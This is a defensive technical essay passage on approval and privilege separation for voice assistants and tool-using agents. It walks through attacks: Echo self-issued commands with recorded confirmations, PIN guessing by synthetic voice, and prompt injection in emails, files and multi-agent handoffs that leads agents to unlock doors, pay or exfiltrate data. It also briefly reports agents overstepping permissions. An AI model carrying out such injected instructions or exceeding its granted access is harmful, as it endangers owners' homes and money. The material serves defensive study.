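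Family members and others who sound alike fall somewhere in between. An average error rate can hide how often a system accepts them. Krčo and colleagues tested how often their backdoor mistook other people for Dench. On a larger Whisper model, 22 of 320 recordings of people with her accent triggered it, or about 7%. All 22 came from two of the 16 people, whose recordings triggered it 55% of the time. A commercial voice check could have similarly uneven errors, although the test involved a backdoor instead. If a voice check accepted a particular relative 55% of the time, a match would reduce the share of illegitimate requests in the example only to about one in 180.

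False rejects can be just as uneven. A cold can make an adult's voice less like the template, and a child's voice keeps changing after enrolment. A system trained mostly on some accents may be less reliable with others. Language matters too, and Google asks people to train Voice Match in each language they use. For someone who unlocks a door by voice once a day, a 3% false reject rate means about 11 refusals a year, and a 20% rate means 73. A company that reports only the average could overlook the people for whom the feature works poorly.

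These errors are easier to tolerate if a failed match leads to another form of approval instead of a final refusal. The person with a cold then has to take an extra step but can still get into the house. The other form of approval must be at least as secure as the voice check, or an attacker could fail the voice check on purpose to reach the easier one.

For locks and payments, a voice match shouldn't replace stronger approval. The check is still worth keeping because it can stop television voices and many visitors and children who have no cloning software, which are probably more common sources of trouble at home than a determined attacker.

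## Confirmation: spoken replies, PINs and second devices

An assistant can ask for approval before it carries out a privileged action, whether or not it has checked the speaker's voice. This helps only if the source of the request can't also supply the approval. In the Portland case, the same conversation triggered the request and supplied the approval. Separate-channel confirmation avoids this by taking the approval through a path that the original input can't reach, such as an unlocked phone. It takes longer than saying "yes", and home assistants still accept spoken approval for many actions.

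### A spoken "yes"

Requiring a spoken "yes" can stop an accidental request if the room is quiet when the assistant asks for confirmation. It does much less against someone who plays a recording, because they can anticipate the question and record the answer too.

In *ALEXA VERSUS ALEXA*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) made an Amazon Echo obey commands from its own loudspeaker. The Echo played the attacker's audio, its microphone picked up the sound, and Alexa handled it as a request from the owner. When Alexa asked for confirmation, the attacker could supply the reply in the same audio.

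The attacker first needed a way to play audio on the Echo. They could get the owner to open a malicious radio skill, or pair a phone or laptop with the Echo over Bluetooth. Pairing required no PIN, but the attacker had to be near the Echo for about 25 seconds. In all three homes where the researchers tried Bluetooth, they could later reconnect and issue commands from outside, 3 to 8 metres away and through one or two walls.

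An Echo normally lowers its volume when it detects the wake word, which made long commands hard to recognise. At the lower volume, commands to dial a phone number always failed, even with the best synthetic voices. The results below depend on a further flaw that kept the volume up and doubled the recognition rate on average.

| Action | Successful attempts | Did Alexa ask for a "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
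| Turning off lights | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | Sometimes |
| Calling a phone number | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | Yes |
| Changing a calendar | 8 of 9 (88.9%) | Sometimes |
| Buying something on Amazon | 5 of 5 (100%) | Yes |

The confirmation question apparently stopped none of these attempts. The calls failed because Alexa misheard some of the numbers. In one of the five purchases, Alexa also misheard the product and bought a different one.

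The samples are small, and five successes out of five could come from a true success rate of about 50%. The researchers used their own accounts and tested lights but not locks, so the study doesn't show that the attack could open a door protected by a PIN. An owner would also receive an email about an unwanted purchase and could cancel it, but couldn't undo a phone call that had already let someone listen to the room.

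The researchers reported the flaws in January 2021, and Amazon rated them as medium severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later scored the main one 9.8 out of 10. *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (Esposito, 2023) reports that between December 2021 and January 2022 Amazon fixed the radio route and a flaw that let a malicious skill stay open in silence for more than an hour. Esposito describes the fixes as partial and lists none for the Bluetooth route or the volume flaw.

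An Echo that ignored its own loudspeaker would stop this attack, but any other loudspeaker in the room could still play a recorded "yes".

Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask a simple random question instead. A recording made in advance could contain the right answer only by luck, and someone aiming a laser through a closed window may not hear the question. The method fails against a visitor, who can hear the question and answer it.

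### Reading back the action and its details

"Are you sure?" gives the owner no way to spot a wrong amount or name. Google's guide for device makers allows a more specific question, such as whether the user wants to set the heating to 28 degrees.

Reading back the details mainly guards against honest mistakes. If someone asks to send Dan fifteen dollars and the assistant replies "Sending fifty dollars to Dan, is that right?", the user can object. But "fifteen" and "fifty" are as easy to confuse in the reply as in the request. Saying the digits separately would help, and showing them on a screen would help more.

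The confirmation question also has to match what the system is about to do. A language model's reply can contradict its own tool call, for example by asking the user to approve a payment of fifteen dollars when the call would send fifty. Ordinary software should therefore build the question from the call's arguments.

Reading a command back offers little protection when the owner can't hear it. Alexa sometimes repeated the name of the light during the self-issued commands, and a recorded "yes" was enough to continue. Sugawara and colleagues also found that voice commands could turn the volume of some devices down to almost nothing, so the owner might not hear the request or the question. An assistant should therefore never treat silence as approval, because the owner may be away or unable to hear the question.

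### A spoken PIN

A PIN requires the speaker to know a secret. Television dialogue will almost never contain the right four digits at the right moment, and a child or visitor may not know them. The weakness is that the owner has to say the PIN aloud, so others may overhear it.

Sugawara and colleagues point out that anyone within earshot can learn a spoken PIN, and that listening equipment can pick it up from further away. A service often uses the same PIN for several commands, such as unlocking a car and starting its engine, and people reuse PINs across services. The more commands a PIN protects, the more often people say it and the more chances others have to overhear it.

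Products still have this problem. According to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*, one four-digit PIN protects unlocking the door, opening the garage and disarming the alarm. On security systems that support it, Amazon lets customers disarm the alarm by speaking either its existing PIN or a separate Alexa code. The separate code is safer because someone who overhears the existing PIN may be able to type it into the alarm's keypad.

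A PIN also needs a limit on attempts. In the 2020 tests, Alexa allowed three wrong guesses before requiring the phone app. Google Assistant left the check to device makers, and the August Smart Lock Pro had no limit on attempts, no delay between them, and accepted PINs as short as one digit. Sugawara and colleagues had a synthetic voice try PINs through a Google Home, at about 13 seconds each, until the right one unlocked the door.

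| Random PIN | Time to try every combination without a limit | Chance of guessing it in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 digits | 3.6 hours | 0.3% |
| 4 digits | 36 hours | 0.03% |
| 6 digits | About 150 days | 0.0003% |

On average, the right PIN would come up halfway through the search. The Google Home answered each wrong guess aloud, so anyone at home would probably notice, but a family away for a weekend would not. Limiting a four-digit PIN to three tries protects it more than adding two digits without a limit. The last column is calculated for PINs chosen at random, so an owner who chose 1-1-1-1 has much less protection.

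Google's current guide includes an error message for too many failed attempts, which sends the user to the device's own app. But the guide says only that device makers can return this message, so the limit still seems to depend on the maker. Amazon's rules for cars are stricter. After three wrong PINs in a row, even the correct PIN must fail until the owner resets it. A prankster can therefore disable voice unlocking by shouting numbers, but that is less harmful than letting someone guess the PIN and open the car.

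A PIN on one action is of little use if another action has the same effect and needs no PIN. Sugawara and colleagues found that commands for the front door and the alarm required a PIN, but "open the garage door" often did not. They could unlock a Tesla through an unofficial integration without a PIN or a nearby key. Ford required a PIN to unlock a car or start its engine remotely, but did not limit the number of guesses.

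Combining a spoken PIN with a voice check helps less than it might seem to, because a recording of the owner saying the PIN contains both the right voice and the right digits.

### A button or an unlocked screen

Requiring a physical button press stops an attack that uses only sound. Sugawara and colleagues assumed that their attacker couldn't press buttons or persuade the owner to unlock a screen, so their attack couldn't have triggered an action that required either.

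But a button doesn't identify the person pressing it. When Esposito and colleagues tested the Echo attack in homes, they handled the device and pressed one of its buttons during pairing, and none of the residents realised. A button therefore protects well against televisions, recordings and lasers, but poorly against guests.

The timing of the button press also matters. Pressing the button to make the assistant listen shows that someone wants to speak, but the microphone may then pick up somebody else. Pressing it after the assistant has shown the action and its details approves that action.

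In 2020, the Siri and Alexa apps required an unlocked screen for front doors and alarms. This adds the phone's own check, such as a fingerprint or a passcode, but it shows only that someone unlocked the phone earlier. If a person is reading the news on their phone, a command from a nearby loudspeaker might go through without their approval. Showing a description of the action and asking for a fresh fingerprint would close this gap.

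### Approval on a second device

When a smart speaker sends the approval request to the owner's phone, an attacker needs to control both devices. The phone can also display exact amounts and names, and it can reach an owner who isn't at home.

The phone is a separate channel only if the assistant can't operate it. If an agent can read the phone's notifications and tap buttons on its screen, an instruction hidden in an email could make the agent both start a payment and approve it.

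A one-time password is a compromise between a spoken PIN and a tap on the phone. Alexa supports one for unlocking cars, but the owner has to register a mobile number first. Someone who overhears the code can't reuse it. But the owner can't tell from the code alone which action it will approve, so the message should specify which car the code unlocks.

The table compares these designs by the chance that an unauthorised request will pass the approval step once it has reached it. The percentages are illustrative, except for those based on the odds of guessing a random number or PIN.

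| Approval required | Stray speech | Audio recorded in advance | Someone in the room who has overheard the PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Repeating a random two-digit number | At most 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Four-digit PIN, three tries | At most 0.03% | 0.03% | 90% |
| Tap on the owner's phone | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If stray speech produces one such request a month, the spoken "yes" will allow an unsafe activation about every five months, and the tap on the phone will allow one about every four years. The PIN does even better against stray speech, but the phone does better against a person in the room (last column), who can hear and say everything the owner can but doesn't have the phone.

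The 2% for the phone is the chance that the owner approves a request by mistake. It depends on how carefully the owner reads, not on how good the attacker's audio is.

### What Amazon, Google and Apple require

Alexa keeps unlocking off by default, and owners have to enable it in the Alexa app, according to Amazon's developer documentation, last modified in September 2026. When several lock makers adopted the feature, Consumer Reports wrote that owners had to re-enter their Amazon password and set a PIN, which they then had to say each time they unlocked the door. Three wrong PINs turned the feature off. The lock maker eufy describes the same kind of four-digit PIN in *How to unlock the Smart Lock R10 with Alexa*.

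Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* (updated in July 2026) requires an Alexa profile PIN, a one-time password, or a PIN managed by the car maker with at least four digits. Customers who use one of Alexa's own codes must also set up a voice profile.

Purchases have weaker protection by default. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes an optional four-digit code. Customers can also turn off voice purchasing entirely, according to *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*.

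Google's guide says that product makers must require a PIN for the most sensitive actions to get certified, and it advises against relying on a yes-or-no question for security devices. Under the guide, a "yes" is enough to lock a door, but unlocking it requires a PIN. When people use Google Assistant by voice, it asks for the approval or PIN in the conversation. When they use it without voice, they answer on the screen so that nobody can overhear the PIN.

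| System | Action | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Unlocking a door | Off by default; spoken PIN |
| Alexa | Unlocking a car | PIN or one-time password |
| Alexa | Disarming an alarm | Off by default; PIN or voice code |
| Alexa | Buying something | Four-digit code if the customer turns it on |
| Google Assistant | Unlocking; opening a door, garage, gate or window; disarming an alarm | PIN |
| Google Assistant | Switching a camera on or off; restarting, updating or controlling a router | PIN |
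| Google Assistant | Locking a door; arming an alarm | Yes or no, if the maker asks for it |
| Gemini phone app | Unlocking a door | Not available; the owner uses the Google Home app |
| Siri on phones and tablets (2020 tests) | Unlocking a front door; disabling an alarm | Unlocked device |

Requiring a PIN doesn't by itself restrict the lock to particular people. The lock maker Wyze tells customers that anyone who says the PIN to a Google Home device can unlock the door.

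Google says that the Gemini app, its newer assistant on phones, can't unlock a door and instead opens the Google Home app or gives a link to it. According to Tom's Guide's *Gemini for Google Home is out of beta*, Gemini can control lights from a locked phone. This is a sensible division, since a stranger who turns on a lamp does little harm.

The rules in the table cover products that connect to Alexa or Google Home, but not a developer who connects a language model directly to an email account or a payment service. The model may ask the user before acting, as Voxtral-Mini often did before sending email, but a developer who wants approval every time has to enforce it in ordinary code.

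### What people notice

A confirmation also fails if people approve whatever appears, or don't realise anything is wrong. To study the second problem, Esposito and colleagues replaced the Echos in three homes with their own. Judging by their percentages, only about six people took part.

| What happened | How the participants reacted |
|---|---|
| The Echo played and obeyed a command | Everyone in the same room or the next one heard it; two thirds heard it through a wall and a closed door; nobody further away could make it out |
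| The Echo announced a Bluetooth connection | Half worked out what had happened; nobody thought it was malicious |
| A malicious skill answered in Alexa's place | Everyone noticed slow and wrong replies; one person switched the Echo off |

One participant responded to the Bluetooth announcement by asking Alexa what had happened and whether it was connected to anything, but Alexa's answers didn't reveal the connection. The malicious skill captured all 41 commands that participants gave. Most participants blamed a bug for the odd behaviour and said that Alexa often gave strange replies. They also knew they were in a usability test with the researchers' own device, which may have made them more tolerant than usual.

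Status lights didn't help much either. In a separate survey of 18 Echo owners, only 27% knew that a green light means a call is in progress.

Esposito and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice a wrong name or amount in a read-back. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because people who expect an assistant to make mistakes may dismiss an important one. The share of errors that people catch directly affects safety. For example, if two payments in 100 contain a wrong detail, one payment in 500 goes through wrong when people notice 90% of the errors, and about one in 71 does when they notice 30%.

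Nearly every approval request follows something the user asked for, so approving without reading is almost always correct, and the habit this creates makes careful reading harder. A request can also mislead the user if its wording hides or misstates what the action will do.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether people read an agent's permission requests. Suppose one request in 100 is unwanted. A careful user who refuses exactly the unwanted requests has an approval rate of 99%. A careless user who refuses one request in 100 at random has the same rate, but approves 99% of the unwanted requests. To tell them apart, a company would have to measure how many unwanted requests people refuse, for example by adding harmless test requests with a wrong detail.

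### How many prompts a day

Users should find it easier to take confirmation prompts seriously if they get fewer of them. Suppose a household makes 20 requests a day. Twelve are for music, timers and information, six adjust the lights or heating, one sends a message and one unlocks the door. The household also buys something by voice once a week. The last column assumes that one unwanted request a month triggers a prompt.

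| When the assistant asks for approval | Prompts a day | Genuine prompts for each unwanted one |
|---|---|---|
| Before every request | 20.1 | About 600 |
| Before any change to the home or an account | 8.1 | About 240 |
| Before messages, unlocking and purchases | 2.1 | About 64 |
| Before unlocking and purchases | 1.1 | About 34 |
| Before one in ten messages, unlockings and purchases, chosen because they are unusual | 0.2 | About 6 |

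If the assistant asked for confirmation before carrying out every request, the household would soon say "yes" automatically, and most of the prompts would be for low-stakes requests such as playing a song. Asking only before messages, unlocking and purchases removes nearly 90% of the prompts and still covers every privileged action in the example.

The last policy is the least burdensome for users, but it has to recognise what is unusual. A message to a new contact or a request to unlock the door at 3 a.m. is easy to flag. An attacker who unlocks the door when the family normally comes home would not be asked to confirm, so for a lock it is probably worth asking every time.

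Agents can produce far more prompts than a smart speaker, because one request may lead to dozens of tool calls. If someone gives an agent three tasks a day and each takes 40 calls, approving every call means 120 prompts. If only two calls per task send something, spend money or delete data, approving just those means six prompts. Most people can realistically read six short questions a day, but not 120.

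### People who can't use a screen

Voice control is especially valuable to people who can't easily reach a door, hold a phone or see a screen. A rule that requires a tap on a phone could exclude some of the people who benefit most from a connected lock. Google's decision to send Gemini users to another app could also exclude some of them, depending on how well that app works with their phone's accessibility features.

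Spoken approval isn't accessible to everyone either. Esposito notes that disabled people often use synthetic voices to control their devices, but the defences against fake speech that he reviewed reject all artificial voices. He proposes letting users choose how much artificial speech a device accepts. One setting would stop the Echo attack by blocking commands from the device's own loudspeaker, while still accepting other synthetic speech. An attacker could still play synthetic speech through another loudspeaker, so a lock would need a separate approval.

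Limits on wrong PINs can also affect people unequally. Suppose an assistant understands one person's PIN correctly 95% of the time and another's only 80% of the time, perhaps because of a speech impairment. If each person unlocks the door once a day and gets up to three independent tries, the first will be locked out about once every 22 years and the second about three times a year. Counting a PIN as wrong only when the recogniser is confident about the digits would reduce these lockouts, but an attacker might then get extra guesses by speaking unclearly.

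Other forms of approval don't need a screen or clear speech. The owner could approve an action with a large physical switch, a button on a wheelchair, or a key fob that the lock detects nearby. A relative or carer could approve some requests from their own phone, although the owner would then depend on someone else to open their door. A fob is convenient because it needs no action, but this also means that its presence doesn't show whether the owner wants the door open. If the fob is on a table indoors when the assistant hears a command to open the door from a television or someone outside, the lock will accept the request. Adding a button to the fob would fix this for anyone able to press it.

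## Separating interpretation from authority

A PIN or a tap on a phone protects a door only if the assistant can't open the door without it. If a language model decides when to ask for approval, it may misinterpret a request and fail to ask. With privilege separation, the model can only propose an action, such as unlocking the back door, and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to allow it. The model will still misinterpret some requests, but the program will block more of the resulting actions.

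Training a model to tell instructions from data makes wrong proposals rarer, but it doesn't limit the damage from those that remain. A separate program written in ordinary code can, because the wording of an email or a recording can't change the rules it enforces.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. For example, a stranger on the doorstep has no permission to open the front door, but the voice assistant inside does. If the stranger shouts a command and the assistant sends it to the lock with its own credentials, the lock receives a valid command from an authorised device.

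AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns developers that this problem commonly arises when an agent doesn't pass on the user's identity with each tool call. Every call then runs with the agent's permissions, whoever asked for it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) makes a similar criticism of common agent-building software, whose default settings treat giving a model a tool as permission to use it. An owner who connects a lock to an assistant wants the assistant to unlock the door at the right moment, not whenever the model outputs the call.

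The usual remedy is least privilege, giving each program only the access its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to separate choices: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a particular tool, which arguments are allowed, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent inherits. An agent playing music doesn't need to see the lock. But agents are useful because they are flexible, so developers are tempted to grant broad access from the start.

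The same work argues that a defense should be judged by its false denials and the burden it places on users, as well as by the attacks it blocks. Never unlocking the door would stop every attack, but an assistant whose job includes unlocking it sometimes needs permission to do so. The designs below differ mainly in how they decide when to grant that permission.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides an agent between two language models, as Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It never reads emails, web pages or other untrusted material. A quarantined model reads that material and extracts values from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

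Suppose the owner says, "Pay Dan what he asks for in his last message." The plan has three steps: fetch the message, have the quarantined model extract the amount, and send that amount to Dan. If the message also contains an instruction to unlock the front door, the door stays locked because no step in the plan unlocks it and the model that reads the message can't add one.

The message can still change the amount. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the labels. In the logical notation that Nikolaou and colleagues use for their own checks, a payment policy could be

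AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and a tainted value is one that may depend on an untrusted source. The formula forbids any payment whose recipient or amount could have come from such a source. Dan's name came from the owner and passes, but the amount came from the message, so the policy refuses the payment even though the owner asked for it. The same rule would stop a fraudulent amount.

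*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured this drawback by rerunning CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, three times each. It also combined each task with nine injection attacks. Some of the attacked runs didn't finish, and the table leaves those out.

| Model running CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, without policies → with policies | Successful attacks, without policies → with policies |
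|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% → 37.5% | 1 of 240 → 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% → 37.5% | 4 of 382 → 0 of 357 |

Writing the plan first was enough alone to stop nearly every attack. In about two thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. Adding policies stopped the rest but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way because there were only 16 different tasks, but both models showed the same drop.

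Two of the five successful attacks involved a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools ran. Such a flexible plan removes most of the protection gained by planning before reading the file.

Nikolaou and colleagues also found that CaMeL blocked many harmless tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks. At least 17 plans broke a security policy. Most of the other failures came from plans that didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model might fix those.

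Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL's tracking as well. An untrusted value could count as trusted after being inserted into a piece of text. A secret could also leak through a branch the program didn't take, because CaMeL changed labels only on the branch that ran. Developers could fix both of these implementation faults, but they show how much CaMeL's security depends on tracking every route a value can take. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and defences against them, several individually allowed flows can also combine to cause harm.

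Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, enforces its policies more rigorously but lets the plan mark certain outside data as trusted in advance. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the ordinary tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Because the user had already agreed to pay whatever the file said, provenance couldn't distinguish the false request from a real one.

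Some jobs don't suit a plan written in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) considers agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose privileged model may be unable to choose the next step without seeing untrusted content.

### Checking each call against the task

Task Shield lets the agent read everything but checks what it then tries to do. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, had a language model extract the instructions from every message and keep the user's instructions as a list of goals. When the agent proposes a tool call, the model scores from 0 to 1 how much the call contributes to each goal and adds up the scores:

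total(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

Here e is the proposed call, each t is one of the user's goals, and c is the score for that pair. If the total is zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's goals. It checks instructions found in tool outputs the same way.

Partial scores allow for useful intermediate steps. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free deserves a high score even though it doesn't book anything. But emailing Bob contributes nothing if the user asked to email Alice.

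Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. It reduced the success rate of the strongest of three kinds of attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. It also raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%, and slightly raised completion when there was no attack. Attacks still succeeded most often in banking, at 6.25%.

Task Shield therefore reduced usefulness much less than CaMeL's policies did, but it offers a weaker kind of protection because its scores come from a language model. In these tests the same model also ran the agent, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the scorer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one benchmark and one family of models, and that attackers could adapt to the defence.

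The scoring also leaves room for mistakes, because any total above zero passes and the list of goals grows during a conversation. If the owner asks the assistant in the morning to unlock the door for a plumber, an injected request to unlock it that afternoon may appear to serve the same goal. A request such as "complete my to-do list" is harder still to handle, because the assistant has to take its tasks from the list, and anyone who can add to the list can give the assistant a task.

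Other safeguards that rely on a model's judgement make similar errors. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for a classifier that reduces how often people have to approve an agent's actions. The classifier missed about nine (17%) of the 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped.

### Granting only what a task needs

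MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), designed for agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack, restricts permissions instead of judging intentions. The agent starts with no permissions. It submits its planned tool calls, and MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that covers them and prompts the user to grant any that are missing. The user can allow a permission once, for the session or always. MiniScope also keeps the account credentials away from the agent and attaches them only to calls that pass its check.

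Finding the smallest set takes some calculation because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one permission can authorise 24 of the 37 available calls. Let x(v) be 1 if MiniScope grants permission v and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope then solves

minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v), with at least one granted permission covering every planned call.

A permission's breadth is the number of calls it allows. Suppose a task has to read an event and change it. One permission allows reading and two unrelated calls, another allows changing and two different unrelated calls, and a third allows reading, changing and two other calls. Choosing the narrowest permission for each step would allow six calls in total, while the third permission alone would allow four.

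Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, speed and user effort, but not how often attacks succeed. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time. When language models were asked to choose the permissions themselves, proprietary models found the smallest set only 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm something for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. A user making 20 requests a day would see about four to 12 prompts.

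In one MiniScope example, a user asks for a reply to an email about a film night, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. Deleting needs a broader permission, so the user sees an unexpected request for full access to Gmail and can refuse. But if the user has already chosen "always allow", MiniScope won't ask again. It also doesn't stop an attack that uses a permitted tool with different arguments, such as a reply sent to the wrong person.

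*Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces this weakness to the permissions that online services offer. A typical permission covers a type of action, such as making transfers, rather than the particular transfer the user wanted. An agent asked to pay Dan $15 therefore gets permission to pay anyone any amount. The proposed replacement, PAuth, derives a permission for the specific operation from the user's words. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every harmless task and blocked every malicious call. However, *Authorization Architectures* warns that an ambiguous or manipulated request could still produce too broad a permission.

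Other critics question what "smallest" means. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one smallest set. Two sets that allow the same number of calls could expose very different things. Counting calls also ignores harm, since a permission that only unlocks the front door would count as smaller than one that reads five temperature sensors. Developers can substitute a different measure, and they would need to do so for a home.

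*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) raises a problem that no set of permissions solves. An agent can make a permitted call after the reason for it no longer applies, such as unlocking the door for a plumber who cancelled yesterday.

### Rules at the moment of action

AgentSpec is a language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. According to *SoK*, each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. A rule for a lock could trigger on any call that opens an entrance, check whether the owner's phone has approved that door within the last 30 seconds, and stop the call if it has not. AgentSpec can also correct an action, submit it for inspection or prompt the model to re-evaluate it. The last option is a poor choice for a lock because it returns the decision to the component that made the mistake.

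Wang and colleagues describe how SEAgent combines two older kinds of access control. Mandatory access control subjects every program to a central policy that no program or user can waive. Attribute-based access control considers facts such as who is asking, what they want to use and when. SEAgent applies both to a graph of how information moves through the agent. If an email's text has influenced a call to the lock, the graph contains that connection and a rule can forbid the call.

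Wang and colleagues note that such controls depend on accurate policies and reliable information about what each tool does. A fixed rule applies however a request is worded, but only to the actions its writer remembered to include. The voice systems that required a PIN for the front door but not for the garage had this gap.

Rules that look at one call at a time can also miss problems in the order of events. CaMeLoT, the extension to CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. A household could require

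AG(unlock_door ⇒ phone_approval_given).

A plan without an approval step would then fail before any of its steps, such as switching off the alarm, had run. The checker reports the sequence of steps that broke the rule, so the model can try to repair its plan. The checker can verify facts that the plan reveals, but not those known only when the plan runs, such as whether the owner actually tapped "approve".

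Nikolaou and colleagues tested this kind of rule on plans for responding to a cyberattack. In one case, the user said they were short on time and told the agent to disconnect a computer without the required approval. CaMeLoT rejected the plan. A simplified version of CaMeL accepted it, because that version tracked only where data came from and the instruction to skip approval had come from the user.

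### When the request itself is wrong

These designs protect the user's request from other material but assume that the request itself is genuine. CaMeL builds its plan from the request. Task Shield adds the user's instructions to its list of goals without checking them. Zhu and colleagues trust the user's intentions and main instructions, but account for malicious text that the user pasted in by accident.

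That is usually reasonable when the user types the request. A voice assistant has to guess the request from audio, and if it guesses wrong, a plan that follows the guess faithfully will carry out the wrong request. The table applies each design's logic to three cases.

| What reaches the agent | CaMeL | Task Shield | MiniScope | Rule requiring approval by phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email the owner wants summarised, with an instruction to unlock the door | No step in the plan unlocks it | Blocks the call if it scores zero | Asks the owner, unless they have already allowed unlocking | Asks the owner |
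| "Send Dan fifty dollars", when the owner said "fifteen" | Allows it, because 50 came from the request | Allows it | Allows it if the owner has allowed payments | Shows $50 on the phone |
| "Unlock the back door", from a television or misheard from "lock" | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it if the owner has allowed unlocking | Asks the owner |

Only the last column helps with all three, because it gets new information from the owner instead of relying on the original input. It still depends on the owner reading the screen.

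Hidden instructions in audio create the same difficulty. Chen, Wang and colleagues made models act on them as if the user had given them. To apply CaMeL's separation to sound, a developer would have to keep the recording away from the privileged model, which is hard when the user's request arrives through the same microphone.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a close parallel in systems where one agent gives work to another. They asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of some job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, a second summarised the results, and a third sent messages. The database contained an instruction to email the information to an outside address.

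The first two agents' plans didn't change. But the second agent put the summary inside its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next. A speech recogniser can do the same when it turns sound from an unknown source into text marked as the user's.

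The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a set of tasks adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks as a result, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The 0.2% average shows that most of the attacks tested didn't exploit the weakness multi-CaMeL addresses, so an attack that does exploit it can succeed reliably even when the overall rate is low.

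A voice assistant would need separate channels too, one for the owner's words and one for every other sound. The voice-separation software that Liu, Li and colleagues built would be a starting point, though it raises false alarms in busy rooms.

### Limits on voice agents in services

Businesses face the same problem when a voice agent answers customer calls. Aegis, a framework for testing voice agents in services such as banking, checks for leaks of private information and unsafe behaviour. Wang and colleagues report that it exposed failures involving governance, resource use and excessive privileges.

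Restricting access to data can prevent only some of these failures. If the database never gives the agent a customer's full account number, no caller can persuade the agent to read it out. But an agent that handles card limits has to be able to change them, and a caller with a convincing story may get an increase without learning any secret. Another caller could tie up the agent with endless requests without touching private data. Preventing the last two failures takes rules about the operations themselves, such as a maximum increase, a check on the caller's identity that the agent can't waive, and a limit on the length or number of calls.

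### A policy for one home

AWS recommends human review before high-risk changes and warns against skipping it for actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse. The table applies that advice to a household, using illustrative amounts and times.

| Action | Harm if wrong, and whether the owner can undo it | Required source | Confirmation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play music, set a timer, switch lights | Trivial; yes | Anyone in the room | None | Maximum volume at night |
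| Change the heating | A cold house or a higher bill; partly | Anyone in the room | None | 16–23°C; phone approval outside that range |
| Lock a door, arm the alarm | Someone shut out; yes | Anyone in the room | The assistant announces it | People inside can always leave by hand |
| Send a message | Embarrassment or a leak; no | A recognised household voice | The assistant reads back the recipient and text | Known contacts only; 30-second delay |
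| Buy something | Lost money; usually | A recognised adult voice | Phone shows the item and price | $50 an order, $150 a month; saved address only |
| Send money | Lost money; often not | The owner | Fingerprint on a phone that shows the recipient and amount | $200 a day; 24-hour wait for a new recipient |
| Unlock or open any entrance, disarm the alarm | Burglary or violence; no | The owner or someone they have authorised | Fresh fingerprint on a phone, or a button on a key fob | One entrance per approval, which expires after 30 seconds |
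| Loosen these rules, add a voice profile | Any of the above; partly | The owner, in the app | Fingerprint | Never by voice; 24-hour wait |

The table doesn't list emails, web pages or recordings as permitted sources. The assistant may read them aloud or summarise them, but it can't treat their contents as requests for action.

Unlocking is harder than locking because the errors have different consequences. Locking the door by mistake may leave someone outside until another person lets them in, while unlocking it by mistake may let in a burglar. Relocking the door two minutes later doesn't undo a burglary. A policy should therefore depend on whether the owner can undo the consequences, not just on whether the device can reverse the command.

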